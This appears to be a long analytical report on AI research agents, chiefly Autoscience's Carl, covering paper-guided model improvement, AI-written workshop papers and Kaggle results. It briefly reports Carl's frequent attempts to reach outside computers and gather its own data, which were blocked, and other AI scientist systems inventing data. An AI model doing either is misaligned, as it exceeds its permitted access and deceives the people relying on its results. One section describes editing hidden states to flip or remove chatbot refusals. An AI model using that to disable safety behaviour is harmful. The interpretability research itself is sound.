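Next, the team took the papers behind nine methods on the leaderboard, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise each one, and gave ERA one summary at a time. ERA's version beat the published one for eight of the nine methods. The best scored 14% higher than ComBat. It came from a paper on BBKNN, a method that links each cell to similar cells from every laboratory. ERA's version also applied ComBat's correction before looking for similar cells, which the original did not do. The researchers changed this step by hand in both ERA's program and the published one, and confirmed that it was critical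 to the improvement.

They then deliberately combined methods, pairing up 11 basic versions (the one without advice, the nine from the leaderboard and one more published method) and having ERA build a hybrid from each of the 55 pairs. Of the hybrids, 24 beat both versions they were built from, 22 beat one and nine beat neither.

Not every paper seems to have helped. Ten of the 11 basic versions started from a published method, and five of those beat everything on the leaderboard. The version without advice from a paper did too, so it must have scored higher than the other five. A paper seems to work best as one of many starting points, with experiments used to decide which to keep.

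People also did most of the selection in this test. They chose the nine methods from a leaderboard, and six of the nine were its top performers. The closest thing to an automated search was a further set of ideas from two other Google systems. Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, supplied nine ideas, and four led to programs that beat the leaderboard. AI co-scientist, which generates hypotheses, supplied 12, and only one led to such a program. Of the 55 hybrids, 29 beat the leaderboard. The numbers are small, but ideas that people had already selected succeeded more often than ideas that AI systems had to find.

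In another test, ERA used brief public descriptions to rebuild eight models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions, and six beat the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used. A bank would have the same problem if a method needed data it doesn't keep, such as records of which phone made each payment.

### What shared code did for Kaggle agents

*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the same agent with and without outside knowledge, though it uses code and discussions from Kaggle instead of papers. The researchers collected 12,951 discussions and 15,733 shared programs from 75 past contests, all posted before the deadlines, so that an agent could see only what human contestants could have seen.

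CoMind, their own system, imitates a Kaggle community. It starts with some of the best-scoring programs and most popular discussions from the contest. In each round:

1. A coordinator picks a few promising items.
2. An analyser scores them from 0 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency.
3. A third agent proposes many ideas, drops the weak ones and remembers the rest.
4. Several coding agents try different ideas in parallel.
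5. An evaluator scores the results against answers that the coding agents can't see.

Successful programs then join the shared collection, where later rounds can build on them. In eight live contests, CoMind finished ahead of 92.6% of human competitors on average. In five of them it beat the best publicly shared program, so it did more than copy existing work.

In the controlled comparison, Li and colleagues tested CoMind and three versions of AIDE, an earlier agent, on 20 past contests, with five hours for each contest. The first version of AIDE had no outside material, the second saw popular shared programs, and the third could search. The third drew on the ten most popular discussions and programs, used embeddings to find matches, and had a language model choose which ones to summarise. All the agents used OpenAI's o4-mini language model. The table gives the average percentage of human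 competitors that each agent beat.

| Type of contest | AIDE alone | AIDE with shared code | AIDE with search | CoMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of data (4) | 48 | 67 | 69 | 66 |
| Classifying images (8) | 53 | 46 | 43 | 60 |
| Classifying text (3) | 61 | 16 | 34 | 74 |
| Turning one sequence into another (2) | 23 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| All 20, including three others | 51 | 47 | 51 | 67 |

On average, access to outside material made no difference to AIDE's results by this measure, although Li and colleagues report that both additions helped on most of their measures, which also include medals and valid submissions. The average combines large gains and large losses. The result for tables of data is the most relevant to Autoscience, because payment records are also tables. There, the material raised AIDE's result from 48% to nearly 70%, but that is an average over four contests. An invalid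 submission counts as zero, so with so few contests, a single one can change the average a lot, by up to 33 points in the text group.

When the team made CoMind start with an empty community, without its usual material, it produced far fewer valid submissions and did worse on the other measures. A likely reason is that a shared program gives an agent code that already runs. CoMind's lead over AIDE with search is harder to interpret because, besides using the material differently, CoMind has several coding agents and a longer memory. It improved more slowly than AIDE at first, and overtook it only after AIDE had levelled off at around two hours.

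Kaggle suits this kind of help because the shared programs address the exact problem the agent is working on, use the same data and often come with a score. Thousands of people have also done much of the filtering by voting. Human researchers rely on similar filtering. Cowan told Buntz that they mostly read papers their colleagues mention or that they come across at conferences. A new paper on arXiv has no votes and no score on the customer's data.

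Both studies also used models from 2025. A stronger model might make better use of a paper, or it might need the paper less because it can work out the idea itself. To test Cowan's claim directly, Autoscience could run the same agent on the same customer's model without papers, with random papers from the right field, and with the papers its system selects. Each version would get the same amount of computing and be scored on a test set that no agent had seen. If the selected papers did no better than the random ones, the benefit would come from having more varied ideas, which a system could get without reading 17,000 papers.

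### Why published gains shrink

An agent may pick the right papers and still be misled by their results. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examines optimisers, the rules that decide how training changes each parameter. Most developers of large language models use AdamW. Researchers have claimed in a series of papers that newer optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet few developers have switched.

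The team suspected that the earlier comparisons had been unfair to AdamW. Many of the papers had used settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 for their AdamW baseline. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and a small model trained up to twice as fast with AdamW. That speedup is as large as most of the gains claimed for the new optimisers.

They then tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers in the same way. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the error by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. To measure each rival's speedup, they estimated how much text AdamW would need to reach the same error. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to match what a rival does with 10 billion, the rival's speedup is 1.4.

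No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to about half a billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A speedup of 2 halves the text needed for training, while a speedup of 1.1 cuts it by 9%. At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster training no longer produced better test results. On ten standard tests, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%, and the one trained with Muon, one of the best rivals, averaged 67.0%.

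Small details of the original experiments also mattered. The optimiser Sophia was compared with a properly tuned baseline, AdamW, but the software didn't fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW worked best with smaller steps on that text than it does on shuffled text. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with under half a billion parameters. Another comparison from about the same time ranked two optimisers above Muon, and Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that it processed less text per training step. A bank that adopts a method from a paper changes far more than the amount of text per step.

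This is a serious problem for a system that ranks papers by the gains they report. It would have ranked the optimisers with a claimed speedup of 2 above Soap, whose claimed speedup was only 1.4. Yet Soap's claim was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, and its developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. An agent that reads papers in full could check how the baseline was tuned and give more weight to a modest gain over a well-tuned baseline than to a large gain over a weak one. That would be a better use of fast reading than covering more papers.

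The literature is still useful despite the study's findings. Several of the new optimisers were in fact faster, and Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2. Some gains also remain when the baseline is well tuned. Aygün and colleagues tuned the settings of published methods in their gene-activity test, and ERA's versions still did better.

### What it costs to check every claim

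An agent doesn't have to rely on a paper's reported results, because it can test the method on the customer's own data with the loop described earlier. This is the best answer to Wen and colleagues' findings, but the agent has to tune the existing model as thoroughly as the new method, or it will repeat the mistake they found.

Agents can run many such trials. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how an employee guided three language models through 850 experiments and won a contest to predict which telephone customers would leave. The winning entry combined 150 of the 850 resulting models. Research papers were one suggested source of ideas, along with forums, shared code and the data itself, and the account doesn't separate the papers' contribution from the rest.

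The cost of testing papers depends mostly on how long the customer's model takes to train. Suppose a fair trial of one paper takes ten full training runs. If the fraud detector needs an hour on one GPU at $2 an hour, each paper costs $20 to test, and a shortlist of 20 costs $400. Tuning the baseline adds $20. Testing all 17,000 papers would cost $340,000, a thousand times the price of reading them. For a larger model that trains for two days on eight GPUs, one run costs $768, and testing the same shortlist costs about $154,000. These figures leave out language-model fees and the staff time needed to check the results.

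Choosing the right papers therefore matters far more for large models than for small ones. If one paper in 20 on the shortlist helps, finding it costs about $400 for the fraud detector and $154,000 for the larger model. If only one in 100 helps, the costs rise to $2,000 and $768,000. A bank with a small detector could accept a poor selection and test more papers.

A company with a large model could test each method on a smaller version first, as Karpathy did with his 20 changes. But the optimisers' advantage shrank as the models grew, so these trials are least reliable for the companies with the largest models, which would save the most money from them. Wen and colleagues also found that two optimisers could swap rank late in training, so stopping a run early can lead a company to choose the worse one.

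## What did Carl's peer-reviewed papers show?

Autoscience has used Carl's papers as its first public evidence that the system works. In peer review, other researchers read a paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building", as it does for human scientists.

### Three acceptances and a withdrawal

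Autoscience submitted four of Carl's papers to workshops at ICLR 2025, and the workshops accepted three. AI News reports that the accepted papers were in the Tiny Papers track. The review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers didn't know each other's names. According to Undark, the reviewers also didn't know that Carl was an AI system.

Autoscience then withdrew the papers, saying that conference organisers might need time to write guidelines for AI-written research and that it wanted to avoid controversy until they had. It gave no scientific reason for the withdrawal. It also argued that legitimate results should be added to the public record regardless of who or what produced them, as long as readers can tell AI-generated work from human work.

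Less than eight weeks after AI News reported the withdrawal, Buntz reported that an ICLR workshop had accepted *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. The paper builds on an idea from the earlier submissions. Its abstract is on ICLR's website, so Autoscience seems not to have withdrawn it. Buntz mentions no new guidelines that would explain the change.

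All of these were workshop papers. ICLR's main conference publishes finished research after a demanding review, and researchers consider a paper there a serious achievement. Workshops are smaller events alongside the conference where people present early results, and many of their papers later become conference papers. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives typical acceptance rates of 20–30% for the main tracks of top machine-learning conferences and 60–70% for workshops like the one Sakana chose.

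### What people did for each paper

The table combines AI News's account of the early papers with what Autoscience told Buntz about the full-length one.

| Task for Autoscience's staff | First paper | Other early papers | Full-length paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Carl to continue or stop | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Copy output from models that Carl couldn't call | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not stated |
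| Correct citations and formatting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help write the section on related work | Yes | No | No |
| Polish the language | Yes | No | No |
| Check the code and rerun the experiments | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

Autoscience said the full-length paper needed only minor human edits, to citations and formatting. That statement covers only changes to the manuscript, so staff could still have intervened in other ways, such as telling Carl when to stop or copying text between programs.

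The continue and stop signals influenced which research Carl finished but, according to AI News, not the specifics of that research. If staff stop five weak projects and let a sixth continue, the resulting paper will look better than Carl's average idea.

The company also filtered the papers after Carl had written them. Staff reviewed every line of code, reran the experiments and checked whether someone had already published the ideas. Researchers from institutions including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley then verified the work at a hackathon. These checks are good practice and make the results more believable. But the peer reviewers saw only work that people had already checked, so the acceptances don't show how often Carl gets things right by itself.

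Autoscience does not appear to have said how many papers Carl wrote before the company picked four, or how many failed the checks. Given the surplus of papers that Cowan described, the company probably had many to choose from. Selecting the best of many papers tends to make their results look stronger than they are, as it does when selecting the best of many fraud detectors.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

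The full-length paper is about why chatbots refuse some requests. Companies train them to turn down dangerous ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The language model behind the chatbot produces its reply one token at a time, and for each token it calculates long lists of numbers called hidden states, which encode information about the text so far. Carl tested whether the hidden state at the first token of the reply already reveals that the model will refuse.

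To do this, Carl trained a probe, a small separate model that takes a hidden state as its input and predicts whether a refusal will follow. Carl's probe used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics:

p(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets w and b using examples where the researcher already knows whether the model refused. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training produced the weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and a constant of −0.5. Then z would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the estimated probability of a refusal would be 0.77. Real hidden states typically have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

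Carl's probe was right 93.1% of the time on a held-out test set. How impressive that is depends on how often the chatbot refused, which the abstract doesn't report. A probe that always predicted refusal would be right 50% of the time if the chatbot refused half the requests, but 90% of the time if it refused nine in ten.

A probe's accuracy should also be compared with that of a program given only the words of the request. Such a program could predict many refusals from words like "bomb", and the hidden state also contains information about those words. The probe's accuracy alone therefore can't settle the paper's question of whether refusals come from these surface cues or from a deeper representation of the request.

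Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the hidden state causes the refusal. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle doesn't stop the rain. Carl therefore also changed the hidden states to see if the chatbot would behave differently. In the three-number example, lowering the first number from 2 to 0 reduces z to −1.2 and the estimated probability to 0.23. The probe's estimate changes by arithmetic alone, so the experiment tests whether the chatbot now answers a request it would have refused.

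According to the abstract, changing the initial hidden states could "decisively flip" the chatbot's decisions. This is better evidence than the 93.1% figure because it tests whether the hidden states cause the decisions. Its strength depends on how often the change worked and whether the chatbot still wrote sensible replies, since a large enough disturbance can also prevent a refusal by turning the reply into nonsense.

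### How new was the finding?

The abstract calls the formation of refusal decisions "underexplored", which was an overstatement by early 2025. In June 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues had reported that a single direction in the hidden states largely controlled refusal in 13 open chat models. Removing that direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The same month, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Their paper won an outstanding-paper award at ICLR 2025, the conference whose workshop accepted Carl's paper.

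Researchers therefore already had good evidence that changing hidden states can switch refusals on and off, and that the start of a reply matters a lot. Carl's paper seems to combine the two by measuring how much a simple probe can detect from the first token. If the experiments are sound, the paper is a useful confirmation and reasonable for a workshop, but it's a small step beyond earlier work.

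The paper also differs from what Autoscience sells. Carl explained how an existing model behaves, but customers pay for a model that outperforms a well-tuned baseline. Like Carl, Mira does need to be able to form a testable hypothesis, write working code and analyse the results.

### The AI Scientist's test at the same conference

Sakana AI ran a similar test with The AI Scientist, which it developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia and Oxford. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in Nature in March 2026, describes the test. The team submitted three papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop on informative failures in deep learning. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

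Sakana's team had permission from ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board. The organisers told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. Everyone agreed beforehand that Sakana would withdraw its papers after the review, whatever the outcome. AI News describes no such agreement for Carl's papers.

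One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two, which *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) lists as studies of mislabelled training data and pest detection, did not meet the standard for acceptance. The organisers said they would most likely have accepted the successful paper, but they made no formal decision because Sakana withdrew it before the meta-review, when organisers weigh the reviews.

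In the successful paper, The AI Scientist tried to help neural networks understand new combinations of familiar parts by adding a penalty to the training loss. It tested this on artificial arithmetic expressions and found no significant improvement, a negative result that suited this workshop. Buntz (2025), in *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review at top*, describes reviewers' complaints about imprecise definitions and claims that contradicted the data. Sakana's researchers noticed that the system had credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to the wrong author. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

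People shaped Sakana's experiment too. Its 2025 announcement says that staff "merely" supplied a broad topic and picked three finished papers. The Nature paper adds that they selected the most promising outputs at each stage, and chose the final three by checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. This selection is much like telling Carl to continue or stop. The clearer difference is that Autoscience's staff edited all of Carl's papers at least a little, while nobody edited Sakana's.

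Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wasn't impressed by the result. She says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* that even a mediocre graduate student could get one of three papers into a venue with a 70% acceptance rate. If each paper independently has a 70% chance, at least one of three will get in 97% of the time, and at least three of four will get in 65% of the time. Carl's papers may have faced a different acceptance rate, but three out of four would be an ordinary result at a workshop like Sakana's.

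### Which system was first?

Autoscience announced its acceptances on 3 March 2025, and Buntz first reported Sakana's on 15 March, so Autoscience has the better claim to being first by date. Sakana calls the two efforts concurrent and says its paper was the first fully AI-generated one to pass the review that human scientists face.

Sakana objects that people had to help write and edit Carl's early papers, and that the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements than most workshops and aimed to be inclusive. Citing Autoscience's technical report and the published reviews, Sakana says the track accepted Carl's papers even though reviewers on average recommended rejecting them.

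Autoscience replies that Carl had three of four papers accepted while Sakana had one of three, that Carl's papers went through meta-review, and that they went to standard workshops instead of a niche one for negative results. The first argument is weak because the numbers are small. If the four acceptances had been spread at random across the seven papers, Carl would have received at least three of them 37% of the time. The claim about standard workshops is hard to reconcile with the Tiny Papers track. But Autoscience is right about the meta-review, since Sakana acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected its paper at that stage.

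Sakana's paper scored well but received no final decision, while Carl's early papers were accepted despite apparently poor scores. Carl's full-length paper answers some of Sakana's objections, but Autoscience announced it after Sakana's result, and people still corrected its citations. It seems fair to credit Carl with the first formal acceptances, though with human help, and The AI Scientist with the first paper to score above a workshop's threshold without human edits.

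Another company, Intology, has since claimed a more difficult achievement, saying its system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Scientific American reports that people checked Zochi's results before submission and corresponded with reviewers.

### What reviewers can tell from a paper

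Workshop reviewers usually accept a paper because they find it clear and interesting enough to discuss. They rarely have time to repeat the experiments, as Cowan himself told Buntz, so a paper with false but plausible results can pass. This matters because researchers have caught other AI scientist systems inventing data. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that journals and conferences should inspect the code and the logs of the research process as well as the paper.

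Reviewers also often disagree. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two groups of reviewers judge the same papers in 2021. The groups reached the same decision 73% of the time, according to figures in the Nature paper, but one group rejected 52% of the papers that the other had accepted. Three acceptances are less likely to be luck than one, but they are still weak evidence that Carl's papers were better than an average submission.

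Blind review can't measure autonomy, because the reviewers see only the finished text. Only Autoscience's records can show whether Carl had the idea and how much its makers helped. Autoscience did restrict Carl by blocking its frequent attempts to connect to outside computers and collect its own data.

Some developers now use AI reviewers, which can score far more papers than people can. Sakana's reviewer agrees with human decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, but it is lenient and would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025. It gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores as The AI Scientist switched to newer language models, which suggests that such systems can now do better work than the papers from early 2025 show.

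Google's results from late 2026 support the same conclusion. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose papers scored higher with two AI reviewers than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 or NeurIPS 2025. The team also reran the code to confirm every reported number, compared the written methods with the code, and found no invented references among 1,814. The system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers at leading venues. A customer choosing an agent to improve their models would learn more from checks and comparisons like these than from another workshop acceptance.

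### More papers than reviewers can handle

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and one of The AI Scientist's developers, estimated that the system produced its successful paper for about $140. The paper took 15 hours, while Schneider says a graduate student might need a semester to write a first workshop paper. The $140 understates the full cost because it excludes the papers that failed and the staff time spent on choosing and checking, but the papers would be cheap even at several times that price.

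Cheap AI-generated papers could add a lot of work for reviewers. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and had 20,518 reviewers. At $140 each, someone could generate 1,000 more papers for $140,000 and increase the number of submissions by nearly 5%. If each paper needs four reviews, people would have to write 4,000 more reviews. The abstract of *The AI Scientist-v2* on ICLR's website acknowledges that verifying the system's output takes a lot of time.

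Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers "are probably going to make things much worse". He said ICLR's main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written submissions. ICLR's 2026 policy requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. ICLR rejects papers without a full review if they contain extensive undisclosed use, and it treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. But Sui admits that conferences usually can't detect AI-written text reliably, so the rule works best on people who are honest or careless.

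Clune accepts that the near future will bring "a lot of slop and garbage", but he expects AI systems to later become far better than people at science, with human researchers curating their discoveries. Maria Liakata, who works on language processing at Queen Mary University of London, found no real novelty in The AI Scientist's approach and expects people to keep examining and contributing to the research. Aaron Schein, one of the organisers of the workshop that reviewed Sakana's papers, doubts that anyone can stop the technology spreading.

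Both companies say they want clear rules. Sakana agreed with the organisers to submit only three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers, and it has warned against systems whose sole purpose is to pass peer review. Autoscience said it would propose a dedicated workshop at NeurIPS 2025 for research by autonomous systems. Cowan told Undark that Carl has built-in standards against plagiarism and false attribution, and that it doesn't use human subjects or sensitive data.

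Those standards don't reduce the number of papers. Cowan expects that there may soon be "research based on prior research that no human has ever read", and he said in 2025 that he hadn't yet seen a fully automated review system he trusted. He suggested that systems like Carl could eventually help reviewers by reproducing results on a large scale. This would address a weakness of peer review if the system checking a paper doesn't share the blind spots of the system that wrote it.

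A separate venue can at least keep AI-written papers from competing with human-written ones for reviewers. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* describes one at Stanford where three AI reviewers score each paper. The venue also grades AI's share of the hypothesis development, experimental design, data analysis and writing, on a scale from more than 95% human to more than 95% AI. Autoscience and Sakana would have had much less to argue about if Carl and The AI Scientist had been graded this way.

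## What did the Kaggle silver medal show?

A contest is less subjective than peer review because a computer calculates the score. Autoscience said in its March 2026 announcement that its system had won a silver medal against 3,300 teams in Santa 2025, a Kaggle contest. Cowan told R&D World that the result was "a very serious proof point that this stuff works".

In a typical Kaggle contest, the organiser publishes data with the answers attached, such as past loans marked as repaid or not, and keeps the answers for further cases secret. Contestants train models on the cases with answers and submit predictions for the others. A public leaderboard ranks them on some of the secret answers during the contest, and a private leaderboard uses the rest to decide the final ranks. Santa 2025 had no secret answers because contestants didn't have to predict anything.

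### Two hundred boxes of trees

Contestants had to pack identical Christmas-tree shapes into the smallest possible square. They did this separately for every number of trees from 1 to 200. According to the contest listing *Santa 2025*, they submitted two coordinates and an angle for every tree, and no trees could overlap. A full entry therefore described 20,100 trees with 60,300 numbers. The prizes totaled $50,000.

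The score adds up the area of the square per tree over all the puzzles, and the lowest total wins:

score = s₁²/1 + s₂²/2 + … + s₂₀₀²/200

Here s₁ is the side of the square for one tree, s₂ for two trees, and so on. Suppose there were only three puzzles and a contestant's squares had sides of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The score would be 0.81 + 0.72 + 0.75 = 2.28. If the contestant then turned one tree in the second puzzle upside down and fitted the pair into a square with a side of 1.1, that puzzle would add 0.605 instead of 0.72, and the total would fall to 2.165. Dividing by the number of trees stops the largest squares from dominating the score.

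An early snapshot on clist.by's *Santa 2025*, taken 73 days before the contest closed on 30 January 2026, shows scores of 83.49 in fifth place and 146.78 in 174th. These scores average about 0.42 and 0.73 units of area per tree.

Finding the best entry is hard, even though checking one is easy. *Maximum Polygon Packing* (2024) explains that even fitting as many identical polygons as possible into a square is NP-complete. In practice, nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer in a reasonable time when there are many shapes, so contestants write programs that search for good arrangements.

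A common method is simulated annealing. The program starts from a valid arrangement, shifts or turns a tree slightly, and keeps the change if it lowers the score. It also keeps some changes that raise the score, because several trees may have to move outwards before another can fit into the gap. It accepts a worse arrangement with probability e^(−d/T), where d is the increase in the score and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers so that it explores widely at first and less later. For an increase of 0.01, the probability is 37% when T is 0.01 but less than 1% when T is 0.002.

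The starting arrangement matters too. *Square Tree, or How To Pack 200 X-mas Trees*, by akaliutau, describes a solver inspired by the contest. It starts from a regular lattice, like the pattern of atoms in a crystal, and then squeezes the trees closer together. Neither method trains a model on data. Autoscience calls Santa 2025 a machine-learning competition, but clist.by lists it under optimisation, which is more accurate.

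### Somewhere between 17th and 165th

Kaggle's medals depend on a team's rank and on the number of teams. *MLE-bench* (2024), which presents a benchmark built from past Kaggle contests, sets out the thresholds. For about 3,300 teams they work out as follows:

| Medal | Rule for 1,000 or more teams | Ranks among 3,300 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10, plus one place for every 500 teams | 1–16 |
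| Silver | Top 5% | 17–165 |
| Bronze | Top 10% | 166–330 |

Autoscience's system thus finished in the top 5% of teams, but no higher than 17th. Neither the announcement nor the R&D World article gives its rank, method or computing cost. The rank would be useful because a silver medal covers everything from 17th place, in the top 0.5%, to 165th, only just in the top 5%. *MLE-World* (2026) bases its conclusions about agents on percentiles instead of medals for a related reason. In one past contest, on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams had a perfect score of 1, so an entry that scored 0.99996 would not have won a medal.

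The method matters because contestants on Kaggle can share their work. In most contests, contestants still have to run a shared program and usually improve it, but in Santa 2025 a shared file of coordinates would be a finished entry that anyone could submit. The teams in 142nd and 144th place in the early snapshot both scored 88.33, which suggests they submitted the same arrangements. A team could also start from a shared file, shrink one square and pass everyone who had submitted the file unchanged. The medal would be a smaller achievement if Autoscience's agents started from other people's arrangements.

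The contest also suited Autoscience's practice of running about 100 agents and keeping the best results. Because the 200 puzzles are independent, the company could take the smallest square for each puzzle from any agent. If one agent scored 0.40 and 0.38 on two puzzles and another scored 0.39 and 0.41, the combined entry would score 0.39 + 0.38 = 0.77, better than the agents' totals of 0.78 and 0.80. Choosing the best of many attempts would not create a selection effect, since the number of attempts doesn't change a square's size. But a team with more computers can make more attempts, so a silver medal that cost $1,000 in computing would be much more impressive than one that cost $100,000.

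### Was it the first?

Autoscience says this was the first time a fully autonomous system had placed in a live, featured Kaggle competition. R&D World's version of the claim adds that the contest had prize money. Each of these qualifiers excludes some earlier result. Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks* describes featured competitions as Kaggle's most important kind. They can attract several thousand teams and usually offer a significant prize.

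The word "live" excludes Agent K, a system built by researchers at Huawei and University College London. *Agent K* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on 81 contests, in which Kaggle scored the system's submitted predictions on the private leaderboards. In the contests that award medals, it would have earned four gold and four silver. Under a rating system like the one for chess players, it rated higher than about 82% of the 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same contests.

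That is a broader test than a single contest, and parts of it are closer to Autoscience's business. One of the gold medals would have come from Give Me Some Credit, where contestants predicted which borrowers would get into difficulty from tables of financial data. But old contests are easier for an agent in some ways. The language model may have learned from winning solutions published afterwards, and today's software is better than what the original contestants had. Autoscience's system faced people who could use the same tools and keep improving their entries until the deadline.

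CoMind is a more serious rival for the title because Li and colleagues entered it in contests that were still running. Each run used one GPU for at most 24 hours. CoMind placed 35th of 788 teams in a contest to find aneurysms in brain scans, which would be good enough for silver. It placed 90th of 827 in the Ariel Data Challenge, which would be good enough for bronze. The Ariel contest closed in September 2025, before Santa 2025 began.

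But those ranks may not have been final. A contestant who came seventh in the Ariel contest put the final number of teams at 860 (horikitasaku, 2025, in *NeurIPS*), so CoMind's rank among 827 was probably recorded before the contest ended. Later entries could have pushed it down, and ranks can also change when Kaggle switches to the private leaderboard. Autoscience wasn't first if CoMind kept either place to the end and the contest counted as featured.

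causaLens makes a competing claim. Its undated product page, *AI Data Scientist*, describes a system that won one gold and two silver Kaggle medals and ran "without human intervention". The page names no contest, so readers can't tell whether those medals came before Autoscience's or whether the contests were live. Autoscience's claim may well be true, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm it.

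### An outright win on another site

Limiting the claim to Kaggle leaves out the strongest comparable result. On 14 December 2025, while Santa 2025 was still running, ALE-Agent won AHC058, a live four-hour contest on the Japanese programming competition site AtCoder, against 804 people. ALE-Agent was developed by Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist. Like Santa 2025, the contest was about optimisation. Contestants wrote programs to plan a factory over 500 steps, choosing when to upgrade machines that produce apples and when to upgrade machines that build other machines.

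The problem's author expected contestants to build a rough plan one choice at a time and then refine it by simulated annealing. ALE-Agent did both, but its simulated annealing could also rebuild large parts of the plan at once. This helped because a plan that invests in the wrong type of machine is hard to fix with small changes. The agent also gave machines some value before they started working, which favoured investments that would bring returns later.

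Sakana published far more about its win than Autoscience did in its announcement. ALE-Agent called two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 4,773 times over the four hours, or about 20 times a minute. The entry cost about $1,300. Sakana also released logs and the agent's record in earlier contests, none of which it had won. The agent's overall rating would put it 66th among the site's active users. Without a similar record from Autoscience, outsiders can't tell whether its medal is typical of its system or the best of several entries.

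Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. He concluded from the logs that people were still better at making the initial plan, and that the agent's advantage was an "overwhelming number of trial-and-error steps" combined with a language model's reasoning. A company that runs 100 agents at once has the same advantage, which also helps in packing trees.

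### Entries that people steered

Several other teams have done well in live contests using agents, with people making the main decisions. The Kavli Institute for Cosmology, Cambridge, reports that a team including its researchers won the first phase of a 2025 astrophysics contest with an agent system guided by people. People also guided the agents in the Kaggle win that NVIDIA describes.

Lukyanenko's *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* is the most informative account. His team came 93rd of more than 6,000 in a three-month contest in 2026 to predict the geology along oil and gas wells. Agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and later OpenAI's Codex, wrote essentially all of his code. He chose what to try next, often after using ChatGPT's Deep Research to look for papers and possible approaches.

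| Entry | Contest | Live or past | Who chose the direction | Result | Trained models on data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscience's system | Santa 2025 | Live | The system, according to the company | Silver, rank not announced | Not required |
| Agent K | 81 Kaggle contests | Past | The system | Equivalent of 4 gold and 4 silver where medals were on offer | Yes |
| CoMind | 8 Kaggle contests | Live, perhaps not final ranks | The system, using people's shared code | 35th of 788 in the best-known medical contest | Yes |
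| ALE-Agent | AHC058 | Live | The system | 1st, against 804 people | No |
| Lukyanenko's team | Wellbore geology | Live | Lukyanenko | Silver, 93rd of more than 6,000 | Yes |

Lukyanenko ranked in the top 1.6%, which may have been better or worse than Autoscience's rank. His agents' work was much closer to what Autoscience sells, but he made the decisions that Autoscience says its system can make alone.

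### From packing trees to catching fraud

There is a good case that the skill behind the medal carries over to customers' models. To do well in Santa 2025, a system had to come up with ideas, turn them into fast, correct code, and drop the ones that failed. An agent improving a fraud detector has to do the same. If Autoscience's system did this without help in a contest with thousands of competitors, it can probably keep a long project going, which is difficult for many agents. Some industrial problems, such as cutting as many parts as possible from a sheet of metal, are also very similar to the contest, and manufacturing is one of Autoscience's first markets.

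The medal is weaker evidence that Autoscience's research methods made the difference. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods can compete with systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to get a better score, on problems such as circle packing. A good language model and plenty of computing might therefore account for much of a packing result.

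An agent working on a fraud detector also has to judge whether an improvement will last, since a gain on a bank's validation set may be luck. Santa 2025 didn't require this judgment, because a contestant who shrank a square by 1% had certainly improved the entry. According to DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, agents often fit the training data too closely without noticing, then submit a final model that does worse on the leaderboard than one they had made earlier.

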